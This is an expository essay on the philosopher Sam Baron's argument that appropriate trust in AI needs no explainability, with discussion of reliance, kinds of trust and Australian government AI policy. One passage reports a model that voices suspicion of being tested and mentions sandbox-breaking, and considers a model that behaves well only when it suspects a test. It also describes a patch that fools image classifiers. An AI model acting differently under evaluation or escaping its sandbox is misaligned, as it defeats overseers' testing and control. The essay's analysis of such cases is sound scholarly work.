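# Sam Baron on trust in AI and what explanations add

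## Opacity, reliance and trust: the terms of Baron's argument

Sam Baron is a professor of philosophy at the University of Melbourne who works on metaphysics, the philosophy of science and mathematics and, more recently, artificial intelligence. He received his doctorate from the University of Sydney in 2012 and held posts at the University of Western Australia and the Australian Catholic University before moving to Melbourne in 2024. He is also the university's convenor for AI research. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2023 paper on whether explanations of AI outputs give people an understanding of causes, a user study on explanations in medicine (with Andrew Latham and Somogy Varga), a handbook chapter on disagreement and AI (with Anna Sawyer), and several popular articles.

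In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) disputes the common view that AI systems must be explainable because we cannot trust them otherwise. He accepts that some kinds of trust may well need explanations, but argues that those kinds are wrong for AI and that the kinds that suit AI do not need explanations.

### The view that trust needs explanations

Banks, hospitals and parole boards use AI systems whose outputs their own developers often cannot explain. Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that tries to make such outputs understandable, and trust is one of the usual reasons for wanting this. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, found that the papers mentioned trust most often in connection with transparency and explainability, and that many simply assumed these would "build trust". The evidence for this was limited. Explanations have made users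 more willing to trust AI in some cases, but transparency may have had the opposite effect in others, and the reviewed papers' empirical results did not settle which explanations help which people.

Baron's target is the claim that explainability is necessary for trust, or for any trust that people ought to have. This differs from the claim that explanations build trust, which is about cause and effect and can be tested with surveys and experiments. Explanations could raise trust even if they aren't necessary for it. They could also be necessary for well-founded trust even if they don't change how much most users trust a system.

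Both claims matter for Australian policy. The federal government's first policy on its agencies' use of AI took effect on 1 September 2024. Baron discussed it with the presenter David Rutledge on ABC radio, in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). According to Baron, the policy recognised that public trust in AI was low, treated this as an obstacle to adoption, and recommended explainable AI as a remedy. Rutledge pointed out that the policy asked for the *use* of AI to be explainable to the public, which is not the same as asking for explainable AI. Baron agreed, but doubted that agencies could explain their use of AI if the AI itself was not explainable. For example, if Centrelink, the Australian welfare service, sent someone a large debt notice calculated by an AI system that nobody understood, officials could say little more than that the AI had worked it out, and the recipient would have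 nothing to challenge.

The government has since replaced the policy with a revised version, the Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), which took effect on 15 December 2025. The government still aims to strengthen public trust (*Policy aims*), and proposes to do so through transparency about where and how agencies use AI (*Strategy and oversight*). Each agency must publish a statement on its use of AI and name officials accountable for that use. The government also expects public servants to be able to explain, justify and take ownership of decisions they make with AI (*Preparedness and operations*). According to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the government on digital policy, the first new requirement starts on 15 June 2026 and the rest start in December 2026, including an impact assessment before an agency deploys a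 system covered by the policy.

*Transparency and explainability*, the Australian Government guidance that accompanies the revised policy, gives other reasons for wanting explanations. It connects them with procedural fairness, independent expert scrutiny and access to justice: a person affected by a decision should be able to get the evidence behind it. None of these reasons depends on trust, so Baron's argument doesn't affect them. The guidance also acknowledges that most AI systems have low interpretability and that agencies will have to settle for explanations constructed after the fact.

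### Why a trained network is opaque

In one sense, engineers understand the artificial neural networks they build, because they choose both the design and the training procedure. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number attached, called its weight. A unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the answer on.

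Training, rather than the developers, sets a network's weights. It typically begins with random ones. The procedure compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. The final weights are there because they worked, and nobody needed a reason for any particular one.

The main obstacle to understanding these systems would therefore remain even if nothing about them were secret. An engineer with full access to a network that assesses loan applications could print out every weight and every intermediate number for a single applicant, and reproduce the refusal by arithmetic. The engineer still couldn't tell from the printout whether the applicant's short employment history made the difference, because there may be no single weight for employment history, and its influence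 may be spread over thousands of weights. Baron told the ABC that the systems are hard to understand because they are enormously complex and because nobody built them block by block. He compared them with the brain, where scientists know a good deal about neurons and much less about how the whole processes information.

A system is opaque when nobody can trace its outputs to reasons or causes that a person could follow. Researchers can recover some of this information. One family of methods builds a simpler approximation of the network and explains that instead, although *Justifiability and AI* reports that critics regard the results as rationalisations after the fact. Many researchers also believe that accuracy trades off against explainability, so a hospital that insists on a system it can explain may have to accept one that makes more mistakes. If they are right, it matters a good deal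 whether trust requires explanations.

Explainability means that people can understand why a system gives the outputs it does. The Australian Government's technical standard for AI uses a similar definition, taken from an international standard, which requires that people be able to understand the important factors behind the results. An explanation may be global, covering how a model works in general, or local, covering why it reached a particular decision, which is usually what a loan applicant wants to know.

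A system is explainable in practice if someone can explain it now. A car's gearbox is explainable in practice because a mechanic can say how it works, even though most drivers can't. A system is explainable in principle if an explanation is possible, even if nobody has it yet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain, and until then it was explainable only in principle. Hardly anyone would deny that a user can rely on a machine that only an expert understands, but Baron goes much further. He holds that people can reasonably rely on a thing that is not explainable even in principle, provided they have seen enough of how well it works.

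### Reliance, trust and appropriate trust

Baron's example of reliance is a ladder. Someone who climbs it only depends on it not to collapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the philosopher Richard Holton's account of reliance, in which relying on something happening means planning on it happening, which a person can do while having doubts. On the radio, Baron described reliance more loosely, as being willing to use a thing without thinking about it too hard. Holton's account distinguishes reliance from trust more clearly, because Baron's description is close to one of the attitudes he counts as trust.

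Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires. Annette Baier, whose work shaped much of the modern debate, distinguished the two by what happens when they fail: a friend who breaks a promise may betray us, while an alarm clock that fails to ring merely disappoints us. We can also rely on people without trusting them, as a manager does who depends on an employee's work but checks every piece of it.

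Baron distinguishes seven kinds of trust and sorts them into moderate and strong accounts. Moderate trust involves more than reliance but doesn't require the thing trusted to have any attitude or motive. The extra element may be an attitude of the person who trusts, such as the unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, as when a climber stops asking whether the rope will hold. Or it may be an arrangement, as when someone hands over discretionary authority, the power to decide or act on their behalf. Strong trust is the kind people have in one another, where they expect goodwill or moral commitment from the one they trust.

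Not everyone would call the moderate kinds trust. By Baier's test they look like mere reliance, since a rope cannot betray a climber. Katherine Hawley's account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* presents it, drops goodwill but still requires the trusted party to have made a commitment, which ropes don't do. A philosopher who holds this view can accept nearly everything Baron believes about when it is reasonable to use an unexplained system, but she will reject his description of that use as trust. She thinks trust in AI is never appropriate, with or without explanations, and the only practical question is when to rely on it.

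Having trust also differs from having appropriate trust. Trust is a state of mind, and people can trust whatever they like, including a chatbot they take for a friend. Trust is appropriate, or warranted, only if the person has good grounds for it and it suits the thing trusted. Trust can meet one of these conditions without the other. A patient who trusts an accurate diagnostic program because of its brand name has trust that may suit the program but rests on poor grounds. If she expects the program to care about her, better evidence of its accuracy will not make her trust appropriate, because the program cannot care. A government that wants more people to use AI has an interest in trust of any sort, whereas Baron's argument is about appropriate trust.

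### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Strong trust plausibly needs explainability. To be entitled to count on someone's goodwill or moral commitment, one has to understand why they act as they do.
2. Strong trust is inappropriate for AI, because present systems do not have the mental life that goodwill and moral commitment require.
3. Moderate trust can be appropriate for AI, because it does not ask for goodwill or moral commitment.
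4. Moderate trust does not need explainability. Good evidence that a system works can be enough.
5. So explainability is not necessary for the trust in AI that matters.

The argument depends most on step 4. Baron has in mind inductive evidence, which uses past performance to predict future performance. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, summarises Baron's position as the claim that people can appropriately trust AI systems that nobody can explain, given a sound inductive basis. Ning Fan, who replied to Baron in the same journal, thinks that such systems can't be appropriately trusted because they are opaque. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

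Step 1 is a concession, and Baron's conclusion does not depend on it. If strong trust did not require explanations either, explainability would be necessary for even less than he supposes. The step explains why the view he rejects is appealing. People who say that trust requires explanations may be thinking of trust between people, where they are plausibly right, and applying the same requirement to machines.

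After this concession, Baron needs step 2 to keep strong trust out of the conclusion, but step 2 is a claim about current AI systems. He told the ABC it was "quite implausible" that these systems could form moral beliefs or have anything like goodwill. A future system that could do both might be a suitable object of strong trust, and by step 1 it would then plausibly have to be explainable.

Baron's argument works if "the trust in AI that matters" means trust that can be appropriate. An official worried about slow adoption might say that public confidence matters whatever its basis, and the five steps don't show that the public will have confidence in systems it cannot understand. The argument also considers trust one kind at a time, so it would fail if some kind of trust, among Baron's seven or outside them, suited AI and needed explanations.

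Even if every step is sound, the conclusion is only that explainability is not *necessary*. It can still help, just as doctors recommend exercise even though some people reach ninety without it. Baron puts explainability "on the helpful side" of the line between what helps and what is required, because knowing that someone can explain a system makes it easier to rely on. Explainability may help most when a system is new and has no track record.

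Baron also does not think that trust is the only reason to want explanations. The University of Melbourne's *An interventionist approach to explainable AI* describes a research project he leads on how to produce better explanations. The project responds to the harm that opaque systems have done, such as American systems that systematically denied mortgages to Black applicants, and to the difficulty of finding and correcting such faults when nobody knows how a system works. Baron and his colleagues plan to show people different kinds of explanation and have them rate the outputs for helpfulness, informativeness, understandability and trustworthiness.

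## Reliance and the moderate kinds of trust

Baron's defence of step 4, that moderate trust does not need explainability, starts with reliance. If people can reasonably rely on a system that nobody can explain, then any need for explanations must come from what moderate trust adds to reliance.

### Evidence from outputs alone

Baron's main example is a doctor who enters a patient's symptoms into an AI system, which then recommends a diagnosis. Baron told the ABC that whether the doctor should rely on the system depends on how accurate it is and whether it stays accurate across different cases, such as patients in America, Australia and Europe. Researchers can measure this by comparing the system's diagnoses with the diseases patients turn out to have. They don't need to know what happens inside the system.

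This argument's first premise is that people can reasonably rely on a system if they have good evidence that it is accurate across the conditions in which they will use it. The second is that the system's outputs alone can supply this evidence. If both are true, people can reasonably rely on a system without having it explained.

Others share Baron's view. Buijsman, in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, discusses four papers arguing that we don't have to explain opaque algorithms. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) gives the example of an opaque military system that always works as intended when tested under a great many conditions, and concludes that opaque systems could earn at least three of the four broad kinds of trust that the researchers Malle and Ullman distinguish.

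A system's outputs can supply the evidence only where someone can find out whether they were right. A biopsy can settle whether a mole was cancerous. But a parole board that keeps a prisoner in jail because of a prediction never learns whether he would have reoffended, so the system's record can't show whether such predictions were right. An explanation might reveal that the system used a bad reason, but it wouldn't supply the missing results.

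On the radio, Rutledge raised a different doubt. He relies on his car without being able to explain it, but he asked whether it is important that somebody can. Baron replied by imagining that someone finds an alien object in a field. It recommends recipes, and over time she learns that they suit her tastes extremely well. Nobody can explain the object, even in principle, yet Baron thinks it is perfectly fine for her to rely on it.

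Now suppose there are two such devices with the same record, and that scientists could one day explain one of them but never the other. The finder can't tell which she has. Her evidence is the same in either case, so it is hard to see how it could be reasonable to rely on one but not the other.

But the finder can judge each recipe by eating the dish, and a bad one only ruins a dinner. A patient can't judge a diagnosis that way, and a mistake may be discovered only years later, when it is too late to treat the disease. The alien device is a good counterexample to the claim that all reliance requires explainability in principle, but it doesn't show how much evidence a hospital should want.

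### How much a track record can show

Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic system on 300 patients and it gets every one right. A system that failed 1% of the time would have about a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of doing this, so the hospital can put the failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. A 1% rate would still mean about 1,000 wrong diagnoses among 100,000 patients. In general, n cases without a failure put the rate below about 3/n at that confidence, so the hospital would need about 3,000 correct diagnoses in a row to put it below 0.1%. A single mistake among the 300 would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

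These figures hold only for cases like those in the sample. If 30 of the 300 patients were over eighty, the test only puts the failure rate for that age group below about 10%. If none were children, it gives no figure for children. This is why Baron asks for accuracy across varied cases, but testers have to decide which variations matter, and they won't think of everything. In 2021, for instance, Tesla's driving software mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway.

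Duede (2022) goes further and denies that past reliability alone can justify scientists in relying on deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers. Duede calls such evidence "brute inductive considerations". One version is the success of deep learning in general. This is plainly weak, because the fact that other networks recognise speech well is little evidence that a new one will read X-rays well. Baron's examples involve better evidence, the record of a particular system at a particular task. But relying on that record still requires some reason to think that future cases will resemble past ones.

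People can have such a reason without being able to explain the system's outputs. Hospital staff may know that their patients come from the same population as those in the test, and that the developers have not changed the system since. Baron's conclusion can survive Duede's objection if "inductive evidence" includes such background knowledge. The conclusion looks much weaker if the evidence is only a list of successes.

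Test cases can also differ from later ones simply because they are tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in November that this model voices suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Baron made his argument almost two years earlier, so applying it to this model goes beyond what he said.

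More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because a model that behaved well whenever a situation looked like a test would pass them all. Better evidence could come from records of ordinary use, or from tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use. But there are no such records before release, and convincing tests may be hard to build. Researchers might then have to look inside the model for signs that it is treating a situation as a test. That small piece of explanation would help them judge whether the test results carry over to ordinary use, but it wouldn't show why the model gives a particular answer. The case is a problem for the premise that outputs alone can supply the evidence, but much less of one for the view that people can rely on a system without a full explanation of it.

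### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism also justifies confidence in AI by its reliability, but it draws on evidence beyond the system's outputs. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, trace it to earlier work on computer simulations and describe three kinds of evidence. The first is technical, such as low error rates and sound methods for collecting data and checking results. The second is evidence that the system or its data incorporate established scientific knowledge. The third is social, and accumulates as other researchers and regulators debate and test the results.

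Their example is BenevolentAI, a drug discovery system that identified baricitinib as a promising treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could do harm, in particular by increasing herpes infections in some patients, and the team using the system agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those patients. The researchers could debate the drug's effects without tracing how the system had arrived at its suggestion.

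Evidence of this kind helps because a system's track record alone may not show how accurate it will be on new cases. If a hospital knows how the developers chose their data and checked their results, it has some reason to expect the system's accuracy to carry over to new patients.

Durán and Pozzi also argue that explanations don't remove the need for evidence of reliability. When researchers explain a network through a simpler model, they need a reason to believe that the simpler model represents the network correctly. They could build another model to explain that one, but at some point they have to accept a model on other grounds. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* similarly argues that explanations won't solve the problem unless people trust them too.

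The theory counts an algorithm as reliable if its outputs have scientific value "more often than not", which is a very low bar for a system that diagnoses cancer. Durán and Pozzi themselves imagine an accurate system that tells one patient with cancer that she is healthy. The theory still classes the system as reliable, and they leave open whether doctors would be entitled to keep relying on it. They also worry that people will usually have only some of the relevant evidence and give it too much weight.

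*Response: On misconceptions in the ethical assessment of medical AI* accuses Durán and Karin Jongsma, who had earlier defended the theory, of misdescribing machine learning and statistical inference and of ignoring established methods from safety-critical fields. Even if this is right, it is a reason to use better methods for establishing reliability, which Baron could accept.

A more relevant worry for Baron is that this sort of reliability is necessary for trust but not sufficient. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, found this worry common among their critics. Baron agrees that trust takes more than reliance, so he has to show that the extra element doesn't require explanations.

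### The unquestioning attitude

Nguyen describes the unquestioning attitude as a pair of dispositions. An experienced climber who trusts her rope is disposed to accept immediately that it will hold and to deflect questions about whether it will, so she can give her full attention to the climb. A nervous beginner relies on the rope just as much, since only the rope would stop her fall, but she keeps worrying about it.

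Nguyen thinks this kind of trust is more than reliance because of how people react when it fails. Baier held that only people can make us feel betrayed, but Nguyen points out that we also feel betrayed when our own memory fails, even though it has no goodwill or commitments. We feel this way, he thinks, because we had made memory part of how we think and act. He thinks we do the same with ropes and phones when we stop questioning them, so they can betray us in a similar way.

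The attitude can rest on evidence. Nguyen distinguishes what trust is from why someone came to trust something, and a climber may well decide to stop questioning a rope because it has held her so often. Baron says that evidence that an AI system has worked well over time likewise seems a perfectly good reason to stop questioning it. He adds that people sometimes adopt the attitude for practical reasons, because constant questioning would get in the way of using the thing.

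Practical need is a much weaker justification for trust. A climber halfway up a cliff has good practical reason to stop worrying about her rope, but this doesn't make a frayed rope safer. Practical need can make it sensible to stop asking once the evidence is good enough, but appropriate trust still requires that evidence.

Baron also describes the attitude as more or less up to the person who adopts it, but Nguyen is less optimistic about this. Many beginning climbers know that modern ropes don't break in normal use and still can't stop worrying. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has them jump off the wall again and again until falling bores them. Likewise, the public may go on worrying after a government publishes excellent test results.

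Unquestioning trust requires more evidence than reliance does. A doctor who keeps checking a system will notice if it gets worse, but one who has stopped checking may not, so she needs reason to think that it will stay accurate as well as that it has been accurate so far. An old climbing rope, another of Nguyen's examples, may have caught a hundred falls without fail, but the wear from those falls is a reason to replace it. Software can also get worse when developers change it, and Nguyen notes that the workings of Google Search could change without its users knowing. A hospital can have a separate team keep testing the system so that its doctors don't have to. The team needs up-to-date results, which it can get without explaining how the system works.

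Explanations may even interfere with unquestioning trust. Atf and Lewis see a conflict because explainable AI encourages people to assess a system's explanations critically, whereas full trust means not constantly doubting the system. A doctor who assesses an explanation of every diagnosis is still asking whether each diagnosis is right. If they are correct, explanations are hard to combine with this kind of trust, which is a stronger conclusion than Baron's.

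Nguyen's account suggests how explanations can be compatible with trust. He imagines a memory researcher who studies how memory fails and doubts her own memory in general, but still trusts what she remembers about her doctor's appointment and acts on it without hesitation. Similarly, a doctor could study how a diagnostic system works overall, satisfy herself that it is sound, and then accept its diagnoses without checking each one. Trust conflicts mainly with explanations of individual outputs, if people are expected to examine them every time.

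### Discretionary authority

Baron compares discretionary authority with power of attorney, which lets a lawyer make certain decisions for a client. Someone who gives an AI system this kind of authority predicts that it will do what its designers built it to do. She also has a normative expectation, meaning she thinks it *ought* to do so. The owner of a car under warranty has both expectations about the car. The manufacturer has more or less guaranteed that it will work, so if it breaks down, the owner has a legitimate complaint against the manufacturer, though not against the car.

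The philosopher Philip Nickel published a very similar account of trust in medical AI in 2022. As Durán and Pozzi describe it, a doctor gives a system limited authority, for instance to estimate how likely patients are to need intensive care after surgery, and this counts as trust only if she has both predictive and normative expectations of the system. The terms match so closely that Nickel is very probably Baron's source, although Baron didn't mention him on the radio.

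Neither expectation seems to need an explanation of the system. A good record supports the predictive expectation, and a guarantee can support the normative one, because the manufacturer commits to what the product will do without having to explain how it does it. The manufacturer needs evidence before giving the guarantee, but tests can provide it.

Things are harder when people have expectations about *how* a system reaches its decisions. On Nickel's account, developers are morally obliged to make sure the system respects shared values such as fairness. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that was meant to identify criminals from photographs of their faces, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. A judge who sent someone to prison because of the curve of their nose would violate that person's rights, even if the network were more accurate.

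The judge can see what is wrong here without an explanation, because she knows that the network's only input is faces. If a system used hundreds of facts about a defendant, she couldn't tell from a list of inputs which of them had decided the result. She could change the defendant's recorded race and see whether the output changed, but finding out what the output depends on is already a kind of explanation. Baron's claim is therefore most secure where people only expect a system to get things right, and less secure where they also expect acceptable reasons.

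### Whether opacity rules out trust

Fan's reply to Baron, *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025), which Robertson has answered, treats opacity as a bar to appropriate trust. This might be because opacity leaves people without good enough evidence that the system works. That would be an objection to the inductive premise, much like Duede's, and Baron could answer it with wider testing and more knowledge of how the developers built the system. Alternatively, opacity might make trust inappropriate however good the evidence is. That is much harder to believe, because it would mean that the finder of the alien device should still not trust it after a lifetime of good dinners, and that doctors were wrong to trust aspirin for its first seventy years, before anyone knew how it worked.

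It would also cast doubt on trust in people, since, as *AI, Trust, and Teaming* points out, humans are opaque too. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) uses this comparison in a dispute with Inkeri Koskinen about AI in science. Both hold that scientists need to be able to trust one another. Koskinen argues that scientists can't take proper responsibility for the workings of an opaque system, and so can't earn their colleagues' trust for work that depends on it. Peters thinks they can, and that Koskinen overlooks how similar human and AI opacity are.

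The comparison is helpful but imperfect. A doctor can't describe what her neurons did when she made a diagnosis, but she can give reasons that colleagues can challenge, even if those reasons may not fully explain how she reached it. An opaque system may offer nothing comparable. This difference matters much more to a patient who wants to dispute a diagnosis than to one who only wants to know how often the doctor or the system is right.

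## Trust between people and trust in machines

Baron's example of strong trust is asking a neighbour to look after a cat. The owner relies on the neighbour to feed it, but she also expects him to feel some moral obligation to do so, or to act out of goodwill towards her. If he felt neither, Baron told ABC, she might worry that he wouldn't take the job seriously.

### Goodwill and commitment

Baier thought that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill, rather than on their selfishness or habits. This explains why the owner would feel betrayed if the neighbour didn't bother to come. Karen Jones added, in her early work, that we expect the other person to be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. This helps explain why trust can be unwelcome. The neighbour may well mind the owner counting on him every August, even though he won't mind her thinking he is kind.

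Goodwill is hard to define, though. We trust strangers to give us honest directions without assuming that they feel friendly towards us. We could broaden the word to cover conscientiousness and other decent motives, but Jones came to think that it would then mean little more than having some positive motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she abandoned her goodwill account because neither the narrow nor the broad meaning worked.

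Hawley avoids the problem by leaving motives out. She holds that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will do it. She imagines a partner who comes to rely on her to cook dinner every night. She has never taken this on, so he has no grounds for feeling betrayed when she doesn't cook. On her account, a neighbour who promised to feed the cat, and does so only because he dreads a quarrel, is trustworthy in this respect. Baron also requires that the moral commitment be what moves the neighbour to act.

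### What kind of explanation trust in people needs

Baron's first claim is that strong trust is reasonable only if we understand why the other person acts as they do. For example, someone who has no idea whether her neighbour acts out of goodwill cannot reasonably expect goodwill from him.

Yet we constantly trust people whose actions we can't explain. When a good friend cancels dinner without saying why, we assume they had a good reason, and someone who demanded the reason every time would be showing little trust. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who observed that we are often content to trust people while knowing little about their psychology.

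Baron's claim is more plausible if a general explanation is enough. The owner knows that her neighbour is fond of her and takes promises seriously, which explains in outline why he will feed the cat. She needn't know why he comes at seven rather than eight. Her evidence is mostly his past behaviour, so it is inductive, like the evidence for a machine's accuracy. But she uses it to infer his motives as well as to predict what he will do.

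On this reading, the claim is almost true by definition for goodwill accounts, since anyone who expects goodwill needs a reason to think it is there. But researchers in explainable AI usually look for something else, such as which facts about an applicant led to a refusal. They could find all of those facts without learning anything about goodwill. The owner, likewise, doesn't need to know how her neighbour makes decisions to be sure of his goodwill. So the claim about people doesn't by itself show that strong trust in AI would need explainability.

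Baron thinks the kind of trust we have in people can carry over to machines, but that we would have to understand how the AI makes its decisions. This is more than we ask of a neighbour, but there may be a good reason for it. Kind behaviour is fairly good evidence of kindness in people, because we know from our own case and from long experience what usually lies behind it. A program trained to produce agreeable text would produce kind words whether or not it had any goodwill, so researchers might have to look inside it to find out.

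The claim is much weaker on Hawley's account. If the owner knows that her neighbour promised to come and always keeps his promises, she can trust him without knowing whether he acts out of affection, pride or fear of embarrassment. Some trust doesn't even require confidence that the other person will do what they are trusted to do. Parents who suspect that their teenagers will misuse the car may lend it to them anyway, hoping that being trusted will make them more responsible. Such exceptions don't undermine Baron's conclusion, because it doesn't depend on the first claim.

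### Why strong trust in AI is a mistake

The second claim doesn't depend on opacity. A mechanic could explain how an automatic cat feeder works, but expecting it to care about its owner would still be a mistake. Baron thinks we make the same mistake if we trust current AI systems the way we trust people. They lack the sophisticated mental lives that moral beliefs and goodwill require, and he doubts that even many animals have such lives. He also thinks people are strongly inclined to treat AI as a person, and that calling it "intelligence" encourages this.

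Baron restricts this claim to systems in general use today, and acknowledges that some people made strong claims about the consciousness of early chatbots. But he doesn't need to be certain that no system has a mind, because strong trust would be unreasonable even if a system did have goodwill, as long as nobody had good grounds to believe it did. If he is right that such grounds would require an explanation of how the system makes decisions, strong trust in an opaque system is inappropriate whether or not the system has goodwill.

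If researchers found good evidence of goodwill in some future system, strong trust in it could be appropriate, and Baron's conclusion might no longer hold for every system, though it could still hold for many uses. A patient who only wants an accurate diagnosis could trust the system in a moderate sense and ignore its feelings, but someone who treats it as a friend would have reason to want more than moderate trust.

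Baron's point about minds doesn't settle whether AI can be trustworthy on Hawley's account, since she requires no particular motive. Simion and Kelp object to the idea that a cancer-detecting system is "committed" to finding tumours because its designers built it to find them. If a bad design left out the simplest tumours, the system could miss every one of them and still keep all its commitments. It is more natural to say that the manufacturer made a commitment and broke it. To rule out strong trust of this kind, Baron needs the further premise that only an agent can make a commitment, where an agent is roughly a being that can act for reasons and answer for what it does.

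### Reserving trust for agents

Some philosophers think we should speak only of relying on AI, rather than trusting it. In a paper that Pedeferri (2021) summarises, Mark Ryan criticises the European Commission's expert group for assuming in its guidelines that AI can be trustworthy. He argues that AI is not the kind of thing that can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also worries that talk of trust misleads people about what AI can do and obscures the responsibility of the companies that make it.

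Baron agrees that strong trust doesn't suit present AI and that moral responsibility lies with people. He disagrees about the unquestioning attitude and discretionary authority, which he counts as real kinds of trust.

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, treats this disagreement as a choice about which concept of trust would serve people best. A good concept should distinguish trust from reliance, explain how trust can be rational and help people cooperate, account for how people feel when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. Viehoff finds that accounts that restrict trust to agents are neither clearly better nor clearly worse than accounts that don't.

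Baier's and Nguyen's accounts of trust can conflict, as a well-known story about Immanuel Kant shows. The people of Königsberg supposedly relied on his walk, which he took at exactly the same time each day. On Baier's account they didn't trust him, because they weren't counting on his goodwill, but on Nguyen's they did once they stopped wondering whether he would appear. Both accounts are useful, Baier's for identifying whom we can hold accountable and Nguyen's for identifying what we have stopped checking.

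Viehoff thinks the accounts of trust are rivals because they imply opposite conclusions about the same case, whereas Baron presents seven kinds of trust without treating them as rivals. Baron's argument doesn't depend on who is right, because even if only agents can be trusted, explaining a system wouldn't make it an agent.

Viehoff has a practical reason for widening the concept. If AI isn't the sort of thing we can trust, we can't distrust it either, and can only decline to rely on it. Someone whose benefits depend on a government system can't even do that. Viehoff thinks such people gain from being able to distrust the system and say so, because this allows them to be angry and may push designers to do better. He admits that the effects are hard to predict, and that resentment of a machine may be useful without being fitting. Baron asks whether trust is fitting, so he could accept that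 saying "I distrust this system" is useful and still think the anger should be directed at the agency that uses it.

### Trustworthiness as meeting obligations

Simion and Kelp think, as Baron does, that goodwill is too human a standard for AI, but they conclude that philosophers need a different account of trustworthiness. On their account, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations. A machine can have obligations without a mind because it has a function. A heart, for example, ought to pump blood and is malfunctioning if it doesn't, even though it doesn't intend anything.

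An AI system can have a function because its designers intended it, or because systems of its kind have done something useful, which helps explain why people keep making them. These two functions can conflict. A cancer detector designed to ignore simple tumours does what its designers intended, but people keep making cancer detectors because such detectors find tumours. Simion and Kelp give priority to the function that comes from the history of such systems, so they count this detector as less trustworthy than a normal one.

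Baron did not name Viehoff or Simion and Kelp on the radio, so any comparison with them is inferred from his view. He is close to Simion and Kelp when he says that people who give an AI discretionary authority think it ought to do its job. They disagree about betrayal. Kelp and Simion (2024) suggest in *Trustworthy AI* that an AI can betray us if betrayal means failing to do what someone was entitled to expect, while Baron thinks only the people who made the AI can betray us.

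Simion and Kelp's account could be a serious problem for Baron, because they think some systems have an obligation to be explainable. Their example is credit scoring, where people need to know why a bank turned them down so that they can improve their score. They don't think a diagnostic system has to be explainable to patients, most of whom couldn't follow the explanation. If they are right about credit scoring, a kind of trust that suits AI sometimes requires explanations.

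However, the need for explanation comes from the particular job, not from trust in general. A maths teacher has to explain answers to be trustworthy because explaining is part of teaching, but a calculator doesn't. A bank could still trust an unexplained system to predict which borrowers will default. It is also doubtful that Simion and Kelp's theory supports their example. If banks keep using credit-scoring systems because the systems predict defaults, explaining refusals to applicants is not part of the history that gives those systems their function.

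J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup, two critics of Kelp and Simion, raise the case of YouTube's recommender system, which might be excellent at keeping people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as a gangster who promptly carries out killings can be a trustworthy gang member. The answer is consistent, but viewers need evidence that the system does what *they* want. The track records Baron relies on must show this too, because a record of holding people's attention gives viewers no reason to trust the recommendations.

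### The people behind the system

Rutledge objected that AI doesn't exist in isolation. People design it, sell it and use it, and they are capable of goodwill, so strong trust and its need for explanations seem to apply after all. Baron agreed that strong trust is relevant here, but replied that we place it in the people, not the AI. We trust the designers to act in good faith and officials to act on moral principles, as we do with any technology.

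Others focus on the wider network. Fei Song's *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) argues that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every machine is reliable. In *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025) extend the network to politicians, the media, universities and governments, and argue that policymakers who want trustworthy AI must first restore trust in democratic institutions. Baron could accept that advice, since it concerns trust in people and institutions.

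An argument from Viehoff supports Baron's reply. If you feel betrayed by the engineer who designed your phone, you trusted the engineer's competence or goodwill, not the phone. But the same argument raises a problem for Baron's account of discretionary authority, where he again directs the moral complaint at the makers. Some of what he counts as moderate trust in AI may be strong trust in a manufacturer, which would require understanding why the manufacturer acts as it does. People could have that understanding without any explanation of the AI.

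### Whether anyone can answer for an opaque tool

Baron's reply assumes that AI is like other technology in the relevant way. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, gives a reason to doubt this. When we cross a bridge, we trust the engineers and not the bridge. Scientists likewise use instruments they don't understand because they trust colleagues who do. According to Koskinen, this kind of trust isn't available for many AI systems. Their computations are too fast and complex for any human to follow in full, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how they work.

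Koskinen's example is a small, brightly coloured patch that Tom Brown and his colleagues designed to fool image classifiers. The classifiers labelled scenes containing the patch as a toaster, largely regardless of the lighting, the camera angle and the other objects present. It isn't entirely clear why the attack works. A scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but might miss a subtler mistake. Classifying data can also involve value judgements, such as which kinds of error are worse, and Koskinen thinks nobody can vouch for the judgements that occur inside an opaque system. She doesn't have this worry about systems that only suggest hypotheses, provided scientists justify the hypotheses without them.

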